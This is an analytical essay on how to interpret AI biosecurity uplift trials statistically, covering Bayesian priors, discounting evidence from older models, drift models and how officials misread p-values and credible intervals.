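This replaces an abstract argument about priors with a question that biologists can discuss. Under the 5% rule, they have to judge whether, before the trial, there was more than a 2.5% chance that LLMs would multiply novices' success by five. Under the 1% rule, someone can go without safeguards only if they were almost as sure as the sceptic that LLMs would not double success.

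The table assumes a prior centred on no uplift. If its standard deviation is 0.5, as in the forecasts, the 5% rule allows a median ratio of up to 1.23, far below the forecasters' median of 2.25. Even the discounted and widened version of their prior, with a median of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75, gives a 9% probability of a doubling.

The same method can be used to test the opposite claim, that LLMs helped with the core tasks. For someone to be 97.5% sure of this after the trial, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would need a median of about 4. Someone with that prior would have been almost certain of uplift before the trial began, so the trial doesn't help prove it.

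Some statisticians object that working backwards lets an analyst cheat by choosing whatever prior gives the desired posterior. Held and colleagues reply that the method doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, because the calculated prior still has to be plausible given outside evidence. That is right as long as the analyst publishes the prior as a condition for the decision. A developer would be cheating if they quietly adopted a prior with a 95% range of 0.25 to 4 and presented the result as an ordinary analysis.

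### The EOLIA trial

Doctors have had a similar dispute over extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The EOLIA trial randomly assigned 249 patients with very severe lung failure to early ECMO or to conventional ventilation, with ECMO available as a rescue. After 60 days, 35% of the early ECMO group had died, compared with 46% of the other group. The p-value was 0.09, so the investigators reported no significant difference. One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than rescue ECMO, while another said that routine ECMO probably had some benefit.

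Goligher and colleagues reanalysed the EOLIA trial with several priors. They expressed each prior as the size of an imaginary earlier trial that would carry the same information, and also built a prior from real earlier studies. A risk ratio below 1 here means fewer deaths, and 0.67 is the effect the trial was designed to detect.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier trial | Median ratio | Any benefit (below 1) | Large benefit (below 0.67) |
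|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | None | 0.78 | 96% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 264 patients, ratio of 0.78 | 0.78 | 99% | 8% |
| Strongly sceptical | 264 patients, ratio of 1 | 0.88 | 88% | 0% |
| Earlier studies | – | 0.71 | 99% | 48% |

Even under a strongly sceptical prior, early ECMO probably saves lives. How many it saves is much less certain, since the probability of a large benefit ranges from 0% to 48% depending on the prior. A prior that favours an effect can still lower the probability of a large one. The moderately enthusiastic prior gives a lower probability of a large benefit than the minimally informative prior does, because it is concentrated around a moderate benefit.

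*Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, a health technology assessment, objects that the reanalysis was unplanned and that all its priors except the minimally informative one were "highly flexible", which could account for the apparent benefit. The minimally informative prior alone gives a 96% probability of some benefit, so the objection is weak against that claim, but it is much stronger against claims of a large benefit, which depend heavily on the prior. Goligher and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their priors after EOLIA's results were public, when it was too late to ask experts what they had believed beforehand.

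Their most useful idea for uplift studies is a limit on how sceptical a prior can reasonably be. They argue that a prior worth 264 patients is about at that limit, because nobody had published an ECMO trial of that size in the modern era. The sceptical prior for uplift has 3.4 times the precision of the 153-person trial, so it is worth about 520 participants. The forecast-based prior is worth about 260, which is still more than any laboratory uplift trial has had.

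If neither side may give its prior more weight than data from 153 participants, the size of the largest laboratory trial, the probability of a doubling becomes 4% for the sceptic and 19% for the forecaster. This reduces their disagreement from thirtyfold to fivefold. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, because people can have good reasons for their views that don't come from trials, but someone who wants a stronger prior should have to state those reasons.

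### Whose prior should count?

Goligher and colleagues advise readers to choose the prior that best matches their own view of the earlier evidence. This works for doctors, who can reach different conclusions and treat their own patients accordingly, but releasing an AI model is a single decision that affects everyone. Suppose the developer holds the sceptical prior, a regulator uses a flat one and an outside critic trusts the forecasts. Under the 5% rule, the developer would go without safeguards, while the regulator and the critic would add them.

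The developer's prior deserves no more weight than an assertion unless the developer publishes the tests behind it. The developer can argue that it knows the model best. It may have months of unpublished test results, and a prior that ignores them wastes information. But it also profits from a reassuring answer, and outsiders can't check evidence they haven't seen. Publishing the tests would let others use them too.

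The critic can argue that the people a mistake would harm never agreed to the developer's optimism. That is a good reason to require results that would convince a worried person, but not to give every worried person a veto. Someone certain of a tenfold uplift beforehand would remain certain after almost any trial. The critic's prior therefore needs the same limit as the developer's.

A regulator is best placed to choose the prior, because it answers to the public and doesn't profit from the release. It could average the developer's and the critic's priors with equal weight, then update the average with the trial's results. The results fit the developer's prior better, so that prior's weight rises from 50% to 70%. Even so, the updated probability of a doubling is 8%, nearly all of it from the critic's prior.

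The regulator should register the permitted range of priors in advance and keep that choice separate from the choice of threshold. Kass and Greenhouse, who analysed an earlier ECMO trial in 1989, observed that thoughtful people disagree because they weigh pieces of information differently. In a dispute over AI, they may also disagree about how bad a false alarm would be. A developer that says "the probability is too low to act on" could mean either that a doubling is improbable or that safeguards are expensive, and outsiders need different evidence to challenge each claim.

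More data would also narrow the dispute. If the success rates stayed the same, a trial with about 400 participants would lower even the forecast-based probability of a doubling to 5%. If the two arms had equal success rates, that would take about 600 participants. At the cost per person of the 153-person trial, trials of these sizes would cost roughly $5 million to $7.5 million.

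## How much should evidence about older AI models count?

Reusing the results of earlier trials adds data more cheaply than running a trial with 400 or 600 participants, but the earlier trials tested older AI models. Hong and colleagues ran their 153-person trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. According to METR, AI companies launched four new frontier models during the trial.

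The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last two weeks or so of the trial, scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Nobody knows how to convert this 17-point difference into a change in uplift, so an analyst has to decide how much the 2025 results should count without knowing how quickly they become less relevant.

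### Discounting an earlier trial

In an invented example, a new trial with 2026 models finds 8 successes among 40 people in the LLM arm and 3 among 40 in the internet arm. The risk ratio is 2.67, and the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.096, so researchers would conventionally report "no significant difference". On the log scale, the estimate is 0.981 with a precision of 2.45. With a flat prior, there is a 67% probability that the models at least doubled the success rate.

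The earlier evidence is the real result for the core tasks, 4 of 77 against 5 of 76, which has a log ratio of −0.236 and a precision of 2.36. Under full pooling, an analyst treats the two trials as one large trial, and the probability of a doubling falls to 25%.

Borrowing means letting an earlier study inform a new estimate, usually at a discount. The simplest method is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power α between 0 and 1:

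posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)^α

Setting α to 0 ignores the earlier trial, and setting it to 1 gives full pooling. With success counts, α simply scales the data, so at a weight of 0.25 the earlier LLM arm counts as one success among about 19 people. With a normal approximation, it scales the precision:

mean = (0.981 × 2.45 − 0.236 × 2.36 × α) ÷ (2.45 + 2.36 × α)

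variance = 1 ÷ (2.45 + 2.36 × α)

| Weight on the earlier trial (α) | Effective sample size | Median ratio | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 5 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 67% | 16% | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 2.1 | 54% | 7% | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 1.8 | 42% | 2.6% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 77 | 1.5 | 25% | 0.4% | 3.1 |

The effective sample size is the number of new participants whose data would carry as much information as the prior. Here it equals the precision borrowed from the earlier trial divided by the new trial's precision per participant. At full weight, the 153 earlier participants provide only as much information as 77 new ones, because the earlier trial had nine successes and the new one has 11 from about half as many people. Quoting the earlier trial's headcount would make the borrowed evidence look twice as strong as it is.

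### How an old null result hides new uplift

Suppose a developer adds safeguards when the probability of at least a fivefold increase is above 5%. Based on the new trial alone, that probability is 16%, so the developer would add them. Giving the 2025 trial any weight above about 0.32 lowers the probability below 5%, and the developer would release the model without safeguards. The 2025 trial could cause this mistake even if its results were correct for the models it tested.

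There is a good argument for pooling, because the new trial had only eleven successes and its ratio of 2.67 could be luck. If uplift hasn't changed, pooling reduces the standard deviation of the log ratio from 0.64 to 0.46. The pooled estimate also has a smaller average squared error than the estimate from the new trial alone, unless the true ratio has changed by a factor of more than about 2.5.

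Average error is a poor guide for a safety team, though, because pooling with an old null result pulls the estimate toward no uplift, and underestimating uplift is the dangerous error. If the true ratio had doubled between the trials, the 95% upper bound with full weight on the old trial would be too low about 18% of the time instead of 5%. If the ratio had quadrupled, the bound would be too low 44% of the time. At a weight of 0.25, these failure rates are about 6% and 10%. A small weight therefore adds some precision with a modest rise in the failure rate, while full weight makes the upper bound unreliable when uplift has grown.

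### Can the data choose the discount?

A power prior with a fixed weight borrows the same amount however much the trials' results differ. Statisticians have developed several alternatives, mostly for drug trials that reuse data on patients from earlier trials.

The meta-analytic predictive prior uses the same kind of hierarchical model that pools tasks within one trial, but applies it to whole trials. It assumes that the true log ratios of all the trials come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and uses the earlier trials to predict the ratio in the next one. With one earlier trial and a flat prior on μ, the prediction is

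new log ratio ~ Normal(mean −0.236, variance 0.424 + 2τ²)

The formula includes τ² twice because both trials can differ from the average. If τ is 0.5, the true ratios in two trials typically differ by a factor of about two. The prior's variance is then 0.924 and its effective sample size is 35. After the new trial, the probability of a doubling is 44%. One earlier trial provides no information about how much trials vary, so the analyst has to choose τ, or a prior for it, by judgement. With ten earlier trials, the data would help to estimate τ.

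A robust version mixes this prior with a vague one, in case the earlier evidence turns out to be irrelevant:

prior = w × informative component + (1 − w) × vague component

After the new trial, the component that better predicted its result gains weight. Suppose the informative component is the 2025 result at full strength, the vague one is centred on no uplift with a standard deviation of 1, and each starts with half the weight. The new result then lowers the informative component's weight to 43%, and the probability of a doubling is 39%.

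An analyst who made the vague component very wide to be safe would borrow more from the 2025 trial's null result. With a standard deviation of 10, the component spreads its probability over such implausible ratios that it predicts the new result badly. The weight on the 2025 trial then rises from 50% to 82%, although the new trial's estimate is more than three times as high.

Commensurate priors centre the new effect on the old one and treat the difference between them as unknown:

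new log ratio ~ Normal(mean = old log ratio, standard deviation = δ)

A small δ means the trials measure nearly the same thing, and a large δ means the old trial is almost irrelevant. The analyst gives δ a prior and updates it with the data. Suppose, for example, that δ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. After the new trial, the probabilities are 33%, 35% and 32%. Two trials with 20 successes between them provide almost no information about whether they measure nearly the same thing, so the prior on δ determines how much the analyst borrows from the old trial.

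The effect of these methods is clearer when the trials conflict more. To show this, the last column of the table replaces the new result with a more extreme invented one, 20 of 40 against 3 of 40.

| Method | Probability of a doubling, 8 of 40 against 3 of 40 | Probability of a doubling, 20 of 40 against 3 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 67% | 98% |
| Power prior, weight 0.25 | 54% | 95% |
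| Meta-analytic predictive prior, τ = 0.5 | 44% | 90% |
| Commensurate prior, three values of δ | 40% | 91% |
| Robust prior, vague standard deviation of 1 | 39% | 89% |
| Full pooling | 25% | 73% |

With the more extreme result, the robust prior's weight on the 2025 trial falls to 20%, and the commensurate prior puts 62% probability on the largest δ. But a 50% success rate against 7.5% would alarm a safety team whatever prior it used. For the moderate results that are hardest to interpret, adaptive methods don't change the discount much. With only one earlier trial, I expect most readers to learn more from a power prior reported at several weights, because they can see the discount.

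### What ages and what carries over

Analysts can discount the evidence from each arm of a trial separately. New AI models directly change results in the LLM arm, but novices with only the internet may do about as well in 2026 as they did in 2025. In the invented trial, 7.5% of the internet arm succeeded, close to the 6.6% in the real one.

Borrowing only the earlier internet arm gives 8 of 40 with LLMs against 8 of 116 without, a ratio of 2.9, and raises the probability of a doubling from 67% to 79%. Borrowing both arms at full weight lowers that probability to 25%, so the choice of which part of the old trial to reuse can matter more than the statistical method.

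This approach gives up some of the protection of random assignment, because it compares the new LLM arm partly with people from another trial. Any difference in participants, equipment or scoring can look like uplift or hide it. Hong and colleagues, for example, cut the yield required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original before they knew which arm each participant was in. A new trial that used the original requirement would probably have a lower success rate in both arms, and borrowing the old internet arm would then hide some of the uplift.

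The internet is also changing, since search engines now show AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues kept these answers from their comparison group, as did Zhang and colleagues. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet arm still reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. A later trial that allowed AI answers in search would have a different baseline, so its internet arm shouldn't be pooled with the 2025 arm.

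Some of what happened in the LLM arm may carry over too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, re-examined the 2025 trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They separated bad advice from poor handling in the molecular cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method at the computer before assembling anything by hand.

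The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM arm as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. According to their notebooks, just 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, so the practical work was less of a barrier than it had seemed.

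Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled poorly written prompts less well. They conclude that trials with newer models could show more uplift. By a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM arm (32%) would have finished, compared with 18% of the internet arm. The risk ratio for cloning would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85.

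That figure is probably too high, because people who chose the right plan in 2025 may also have been better at the practical work. But the calculation shows how an analyst could keep the evidence about hands-on skill, which goes out of date slowly, while replacing the evidence about the quality of advice. Researchers can remeasure the quality of advice within days by giving the old prompts to a new model.

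### Letting uplift drift upwards

Discounting an old null result makes the prior wider but leaves it centred on no benefit. If newer models are generally more helpful, the centre should move as well. A drift model does this by linking uplift to a measure of capability:

new log ratio = old log ratio + β × (new capability − old capability) + difference between trials

Here β is the increase in the log ratio for each point of capability. Suppose an analyst uses the Epoch index and gives β a normal prior with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Over 17 points, the expected increase in the log ratio is 0.68, which corresponds to almost a doubling of the ratio. The standard deviation is also 0.68, so the prior leaves about a 16% probability that uplift fell.

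If we ignore other differences between trials, the 2025 result then gives a prediction for 2026 models with a mean of 0.44 (a ratio of 1.6) and a standard deviation of 0.94. Before any new trial, the probability of a doubling is 40% for the 2026 models, compared with 8% for the 2025 models. Adding the invented trial raises the 40% to 59%.

The 40% comes mostly from the assumed value of β, and the public data are far too weak to check that value. Only two public laboratory trials report success counts for both arms. In the ten-person Los Alamos trial, which used the older model o1, the ratio for success on the first attempt was 3.0. In the 153-person trial it was 0.79. Taken literally, these results mean that uplift fell to about a quarter of its earlier level as the models improved, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 2.6 times that level. But the trials differed so much in their tasks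 and in the amount of help from staff that comparing them provides almost no information about β. Anthropic's trials of written plans can't provide that information either, for the same reason.

Researchers could estimate the drift directly by repeating the same tasks and giving one group an old model. With three arms (internet only, a 2025 model and a 2026 model), the difference between the two LLM arms would measure the change in uplift without any assumption about β. METR notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward, although each arm needs enough people. Companies withdraw old models, so researchers would need to arrange continued access.

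METR proposes running detailed trials about every six months, with quicker model tests in between. If models kept improving at the rate implied by the two index scores, each result would be about eight points out of date when the next trial began. For periods that need constant evidence, METR also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as companies release new models. A drift model would suit this trial well, because each group of participants would share some models and tasks with the group before it.

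Relying on old evidence is also more tolerable when a developer can reverse its decision. A company that controls access to a model can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, but not once other people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. METR therefore limits its proposal to reversible releases where a few months of elevated risk would be acceptable. For a release that nobody can recall, the analyst should give an old null result less weight and allow for more upward drift, since the estimate has to cover every later improvement in how people use the model.

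### Should computer-based results inform a laboratory prior?

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift on biology tasks done at a computer than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. The two studies used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gap between their results is therefore mainly evidence about tasks and study designs, and only weak evidence about how quickly results from older models become outdated.

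The computer-based study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific or technical background and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having access to LLMs and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on coding and long problem-solving tasks, usually one task each under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

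| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Questions and coding at a computer | Hands-on laboratory tasks |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Result with only the internet | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Result with LLMs | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Main estimate of uplift | 4.16 (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 for a typical task (95% CrI 0.74 to 2.62) |

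Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times as accurate, but label the confidence interval as that of an odds ratio. The accuracy figures fit an odds ratio, because multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises 5% to about 18%, whereas multiplying the rate would raise it to 21%. As a ratio of success rates, the uplift is about 3.4 to 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The effect is still large, but combining 4.16 with risk ratios from laboratory trials would overstate it.

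People with LLMs did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people without LLMs and 22.2% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them is less impressive than it looks. Ten people answered most of the questions, and ten is a small sample of novices however many questions they answered.

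On the eighth set, a long virology design task, people with LLMs scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLMs didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. If their explanation is right, part of the uplift on other tasks comes from LLMs helping people find information, and LLMs would help less where good instructions are easy to find.

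*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* puts the two studies side by side.

The review, published in September 2026, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it leaves open how much a result from computer-based work should affect a prior for uplift in the laboratory.

Treating Zhang and colleagues' result as if it were laboratory data would be a mistake. Converted to a ratio of success rates, it has a standard error of about 0.2 on the log scale, so its precision is 25, more than ten times that of the estimate from the nine laboratory completions. Combining the two at full weight would raise the probability that the mid-2025 models doubled success on the core tasks from 8% to 98%, even though slightly fewer people completed those tasks with LLMs than without. Even a weight of 0.05 would raise it to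 21%.

Ignoring the computer-based result would also waste information, because laboratory work includes steps at a computer, such as choosing DNA for the cloning task, where bad advice stopped many people from succeeding. It is better to use the result to estimate how much uplift transfers to the laboratory. The laboratory effect was 1.42 (log 0.35) and the computer-based effect was 3.4 (log 1.22), so the laboratory effect was about 29% as large on the log scale.

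Suppose a new computer-based study found a sevenfold increase with 2026 models. If the same share transferred, the predicted laboratory ratio would be 7^0.29, or about 1.7. But the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62 allows a transfer of −25% to 79%, which gives predicted ratios from 0.6 to 4.6. One pair of studies can justify a wider upper tail in the laboratory prior, but not a precise forecast.

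### Evidence about 2026 models

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial in which people used 2026 models. RAND's 157-person cyber trial ran later than the 2025 laboratory trial, from September 2025 to January 2026, but hacking is even less like laboratory work than answering biology questions is.

The newest laboratory evidence comes from testing AI systems without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that require an AI system to interpret raw experimental data. It describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and areas where the models still fall short. Such tests can help an analyst judge whether AI advice has improved since 2025, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, photograph the right sample or carry out the advice correctly.

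A new trial could change expert opinion considerably. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the 2025 trial that found a fivefold uplift, and the forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If experts have already lowered their estimates of uplift because of the 2025 trial, adding its success counts to a prior based on those estimates counts the trial twice, giving its nine completions the influence of 18. In the invented example, full pooling gives a 25% probability of a doubling, and double counting lowers that to 8%. It also narrows the posterior, which makes the analysis look more precise than it is.

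This risk applies to uplift because the 2025 result has already changed people's views. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk converged on a notably narrower range after forecasters saw the result and one another's answers. Much of that agreement could come from the same nine completions, so it may be weaker evidence than an analyst would expect from dozens of people agreeing.

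Different publications can also contain the same evidence. The observed ratio of 0.79 and the pooled estimate of 1.42 come from the same 153 people, so an analysis can't count them as two studies. Rodriguez and colleagues' work on the transcripts helps explain the result but adds no new participants.

Asking experts for their priors before they see a trial's results can prevent double counting. It is too late to do this with most specialists for the 2025 trial, and people are poor at imagining what they would have thought if they didn't know the result. The analyst can instead use the trial's counts to estimate uplift for mid-2025 models, and ask experts who know that result to estimate only how much uplift has changed since then. That change is β, which the trials cannot provide.

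## Do people decide better when shown probabilities?

The calculations so far assume that whoever receives a posterior will use it as the mathematics prescribes. In theory, a posterior is more useful for making decisions than a p-value, because a developer can weigh each possible level of uplift by the harm it would cause. Only experiments on people can test whether officials, executives and reviewers actually decide better with one. Several experiments show that experts handle p-values and intervals badly, but that is weak evidence that they would handle probabilities well.

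### Experts who stop at "not significant"

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, argue that training in significance tests may lead researchers to treat evidence as either present or absent rather than as a matter of degree. They surveyed experts including the editorial board of a leading psychology journal and authors published in top medical and economics journals. These experts focused on whether the p-value was below 0.05 and ignored the size of the effect, even when the question was only about the data in front of them, for which a p-value is irrelevant. The same habit affected their judgements about future subjects and their choices based on the data.

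In the 153-person laboratory trial, leaving out people with poor attendance lowered the p-value for cell culture from 0.059 to 0.025. But the risk ratio rose only from 1.25 to 1.28, and the flat-prior probability that LLMs helped only from about 96% to 98%. The two results are nearly the same, but readers like those in the survey would see no effect in the first and a real effect in the second.

Showing readers a posterior may not stop them from reducing a result to yes or no. According to *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), a blog post about this research, people use significance tests to "finesse real uncertainty", and this, rather than any technical error, is the key misconception. If that is right, a reader who wants a yes or no will get one from a posterior too, perhaps by asking whether the probability is above 95%.

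### Do people understand intervals?

Confidence intervals are a common alternative to p-values. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students, all in psychology, to judge six statements about a confidence interval. The team considered all six statements false.

| Group | Average number of false statements accepted, out of 6 | 99% confidence interval |
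|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 3.51 | 3.35 to 3.68 |
| Master's students | 3.24 | 2.40 to 4.07 |
| Researchers | 3.45 | 3.08 to 3.82 |

Tossing a coin would give an average of 3, so the researchers did slightly worse than chance. They did no better than first-year students who had never studied statistical inference, and people with more experience didn't score better.

Other statisticians dispute what the survey shows. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) mention an objection by Miller and Ulrich that some of the statements could be correct. Morey and his co-authors still describe all six as false in a reply to that objection. Another criticism is that the design may have produced the result. Because every statement was supposed to be false, someone inclined to agree with technical-sounding sentences would score badly however well they understood intervals.

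The dispute matters less for a safety team than it might seem. The best-known misreading is to treat a confidence interval as a credible interval. For the trial's core tasks, the two were almost identical when the credible interval came from uniform priors, so an official who confused them would still hold roughly the beliefs that those priors and the data support. It would be worse to notice only that the interval includes 1, or to ignore its width.

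### How officials revise their beliefs

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people pay attention to the width. Between 2017 and 2019, they surveyed people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 162 of the 526 eligible attendees took part, mostly because the interviewers could work only during coffee and lunch breaks. The participants were government officials, aid agency staff and researchers.

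In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, participants read about a development programme and assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw new results and revised those probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the estimates and confidence intervals in the results so they could compare each revision with the one that Bayes's theorem prescribes.

That revision should be larger when the new result is more precise. An official who holds the forecast-based prior, with a median ratio of 2.25, should lower the median to 1.5 after the laboratory trial. If the trial had included four times as many people and found the same success rates, the median should have fallen to about 1.1. Someone who ignored precision and always moved halfway to the new result would reach 1.3 in both cases, overreacting to the small trial and underreacting to the large one.

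The participants made a milder version of this mistake, responding less to the width of the interval than a Bayesian would. They also changed their estimates more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, with a 95% range 31% narrower. Officials were more optimistic and more certain than researchers at the start, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

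A 31% narrowing would matter a lot in a safety decision. For a typical laboratory task, the posterior from the 153-person trial gives a 13% probability that LLMs at least double success. If an official kept the central estimate but narrowed the range by 31%, that probability would fall to about 5%. This is a good reason to report the probability of a doubling instead of leaving readers to judge it from an interval.

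It's harder to say how the bias towards good news would affect how people interpret uplift results. In development work, a large effect is good news, but an AI developer would prefer a small one, so its staff might react too strongly to a null result. A biosecurity official whose budget depends on the threat could instead react too strongly to a large effect. Vivalt and Coville didn't test either group.

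Two changes in presentation improved people's use of evidence. Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. They also responded more to new information when they saw the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the distribution, along with the confidence interval. A report could easily add the interquartile range of the posterior, which for the typical laboratory task is a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.7.

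An uplift report that gives the sample size should put the number of successes next to it, or readers will trust an estimate based on nine completions as if it were based on 153.

### A missing comparison

None of these experiments showed officials the same result both as a p-value and as a posterior, and none used an AI uplift study. The claim that safety officials would decide better with probabilities therefore relies on analogy with other topics and other ways of presenting results.

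Researchers could test this by simulating an uplift trial, randomly giving officials either the success rates and p-value or a set of exceedance probabilities, and asking whether they would add safeguards. Because the researchers would have chosen the true uplift, they could work out which decision was better. If they didn't know the true uplift, they could show only that one format makes people more cautious, which isn't an improvement if the model is harmless. The experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of people making the better choice. That is slightly more in total than Vivalt and Coville surveyed, and the experiment would be far easier to run than an eight-week laboratory trial.

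### How readers described the 2026 trial

Hong and colleagues put both a p-value and a credible interval in the abstract of their laboratory trial, so its reception provides some informal evidence. Two online forum posts, a critique of the trial and a literature review from mid-2026, described the same results very differently.

| | Core tasks | The estimate of 1.42 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
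| Abstract | No significant difference (5.2% against 6.6%) | For a "typical" task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 | No substantial increase in completion, but a modest benefit |
| Critique | The same rates and p-value | Positive but uncertain, with the same credible interval | Little uplift for novices doesn't mean little risk |
| Literature review | No group completed them all | "Non-significant" across all tasks, with a "95% CI" | Any uplift for novices is too small to be dangerous |

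The review contains a plain error, since nine people did complete all the core tasks. It also relabels the credible interval as a confidence interval, which is less obvious but also matters. A reader who sees "CI" would probably assume the interval came from the data alone and wouldn't think to ask about the hierarchical model or its priors.

Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 and gave an 85.5% probability that the ratio was above 1. They did not test the estimate for significance. The reviewer who called it "non-significant" read the posterior as a test result, and seems to have noticed only that the interval included 1. This is what we would expect if the blog post's argument is right.

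The conclusion that any uplift is too small to be dangerous goes furthest beyond the evidence. Hong and colleagues never set a dangerous level of uplift, so their results can't show that uplift is below it. The reviewer also based the claim on the ten-person Los Alamos study. With uniform priors, that study's results give about an even chance that ChatGPT at least doubled success on the first attempt. The next paragraph of the review warns that both trials were too small and may understate uplift, but someone who read only the conclusion would be reassured.

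The forum critic had warned that people might mistake a lack of novice uplift for a lack of risk. But an automatically generated summary of the critique kept the two completion rates and the p-value and left out the posterior.

Some of the certainty was added earlier, in the paper itself. In their results, Hong and colleagues write that the credible interval was "likely ruling out" effects greater than 2.62-fold. In the discussion, they drop "likely" and describe the upper bound as "excluding effects over 2.6X".

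Putting a credible interval in the abstract didn't prevent these mistakes in two forum posts, though two posts are too few to show how often readers make them. The abstract also left out the number a safety team would need most, the probability that uplift reaches a level that would worry the team. Readers had to calculate the 13% probability of a doubling themselves, and few will do that.

### How a probability can mislead

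"There is an 85% chance that AI helps" describes how likely an effect is, not how large, though it can sound like a large effect. The table shows three posteriors with the same 85% probability of some uplift. The middle one approximates the result for a typical laboratory task, and the other two are invented.

| Median risk ratio | 95% credible interval | Ratio above 1 | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 5 |
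|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.96 to 1.15 | 85% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.6 | 85% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3.0 | 0.38 to 24 | 85% | 65% | 32% |

A developer could reasonably ignore the first result but should be alarmed by the last. The abstract of the laboratory trial could cause similar confusion with its "81%-96%" probability of a positive effect. Those figures are the probability that LLMs help novices get further through the steps of a task, but a hurried reader could take them as the probability that LLMs help novices finish making a virus.

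A single probability also doesn't show the choices behind it. For the trial's core tasks, the probability that LLMs helped was 36% or 77.8% depending on the analysis, and the probability of at least a doubling ranged from 0.8% to 25% depending on the prior. Someone who hears only "0.8%" can't tell that it comes from a prior that gave a doubling almost no chance before the trial began.

A confidence interval also depends on a model, but people are used to asking whether a sample was large enough, and fewer will think to ask about a prior. A report can prompt them by stating the prior and the probability in the same sentence: "If you thought beforehand that a doubling was very unlikely, the chance is now 0.8%; if you shared the forecasters' expectations, it is 25%."

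The two probabilities describe a real disagreement about the AI models, and printing only one would take a side without telling the official. Some officials will still find two answers annoying and ask which is right, and a developer could quote whichever answer suits it.

### What a usable report contains

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

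Several of the standard's criteria would have helped readers of the laboratory trial. A report should state which results would count as strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators decided this before running the test. It should also give a measure of uncertainty, describe notable disagreements over the interpretation, and explain what evidence would have changed the conclusion. In one of the standard's invented examples, three of eight safety staff disagree with the risk rating, and the report gives their reasons and the company's response.

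The standard's first version covers benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for an AI model, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. It assesses only how a study is reported, so a poor study can earn full marks. A developer could also meet the uncertainty criterion by reporting a standard error, without giving the probability of any particular level of uplift.

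In another invented example, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points is one sign that a model needs a higher risk rating. If a study estimated 25 points with a standard error of 10, the estimate would be below the threshold, but with a flat prior there would be a 31% chance that the true uplift was above it. Anyone who registers a threshold should therefore also state how likely it must be that the true uplift exceeds it before they would act.

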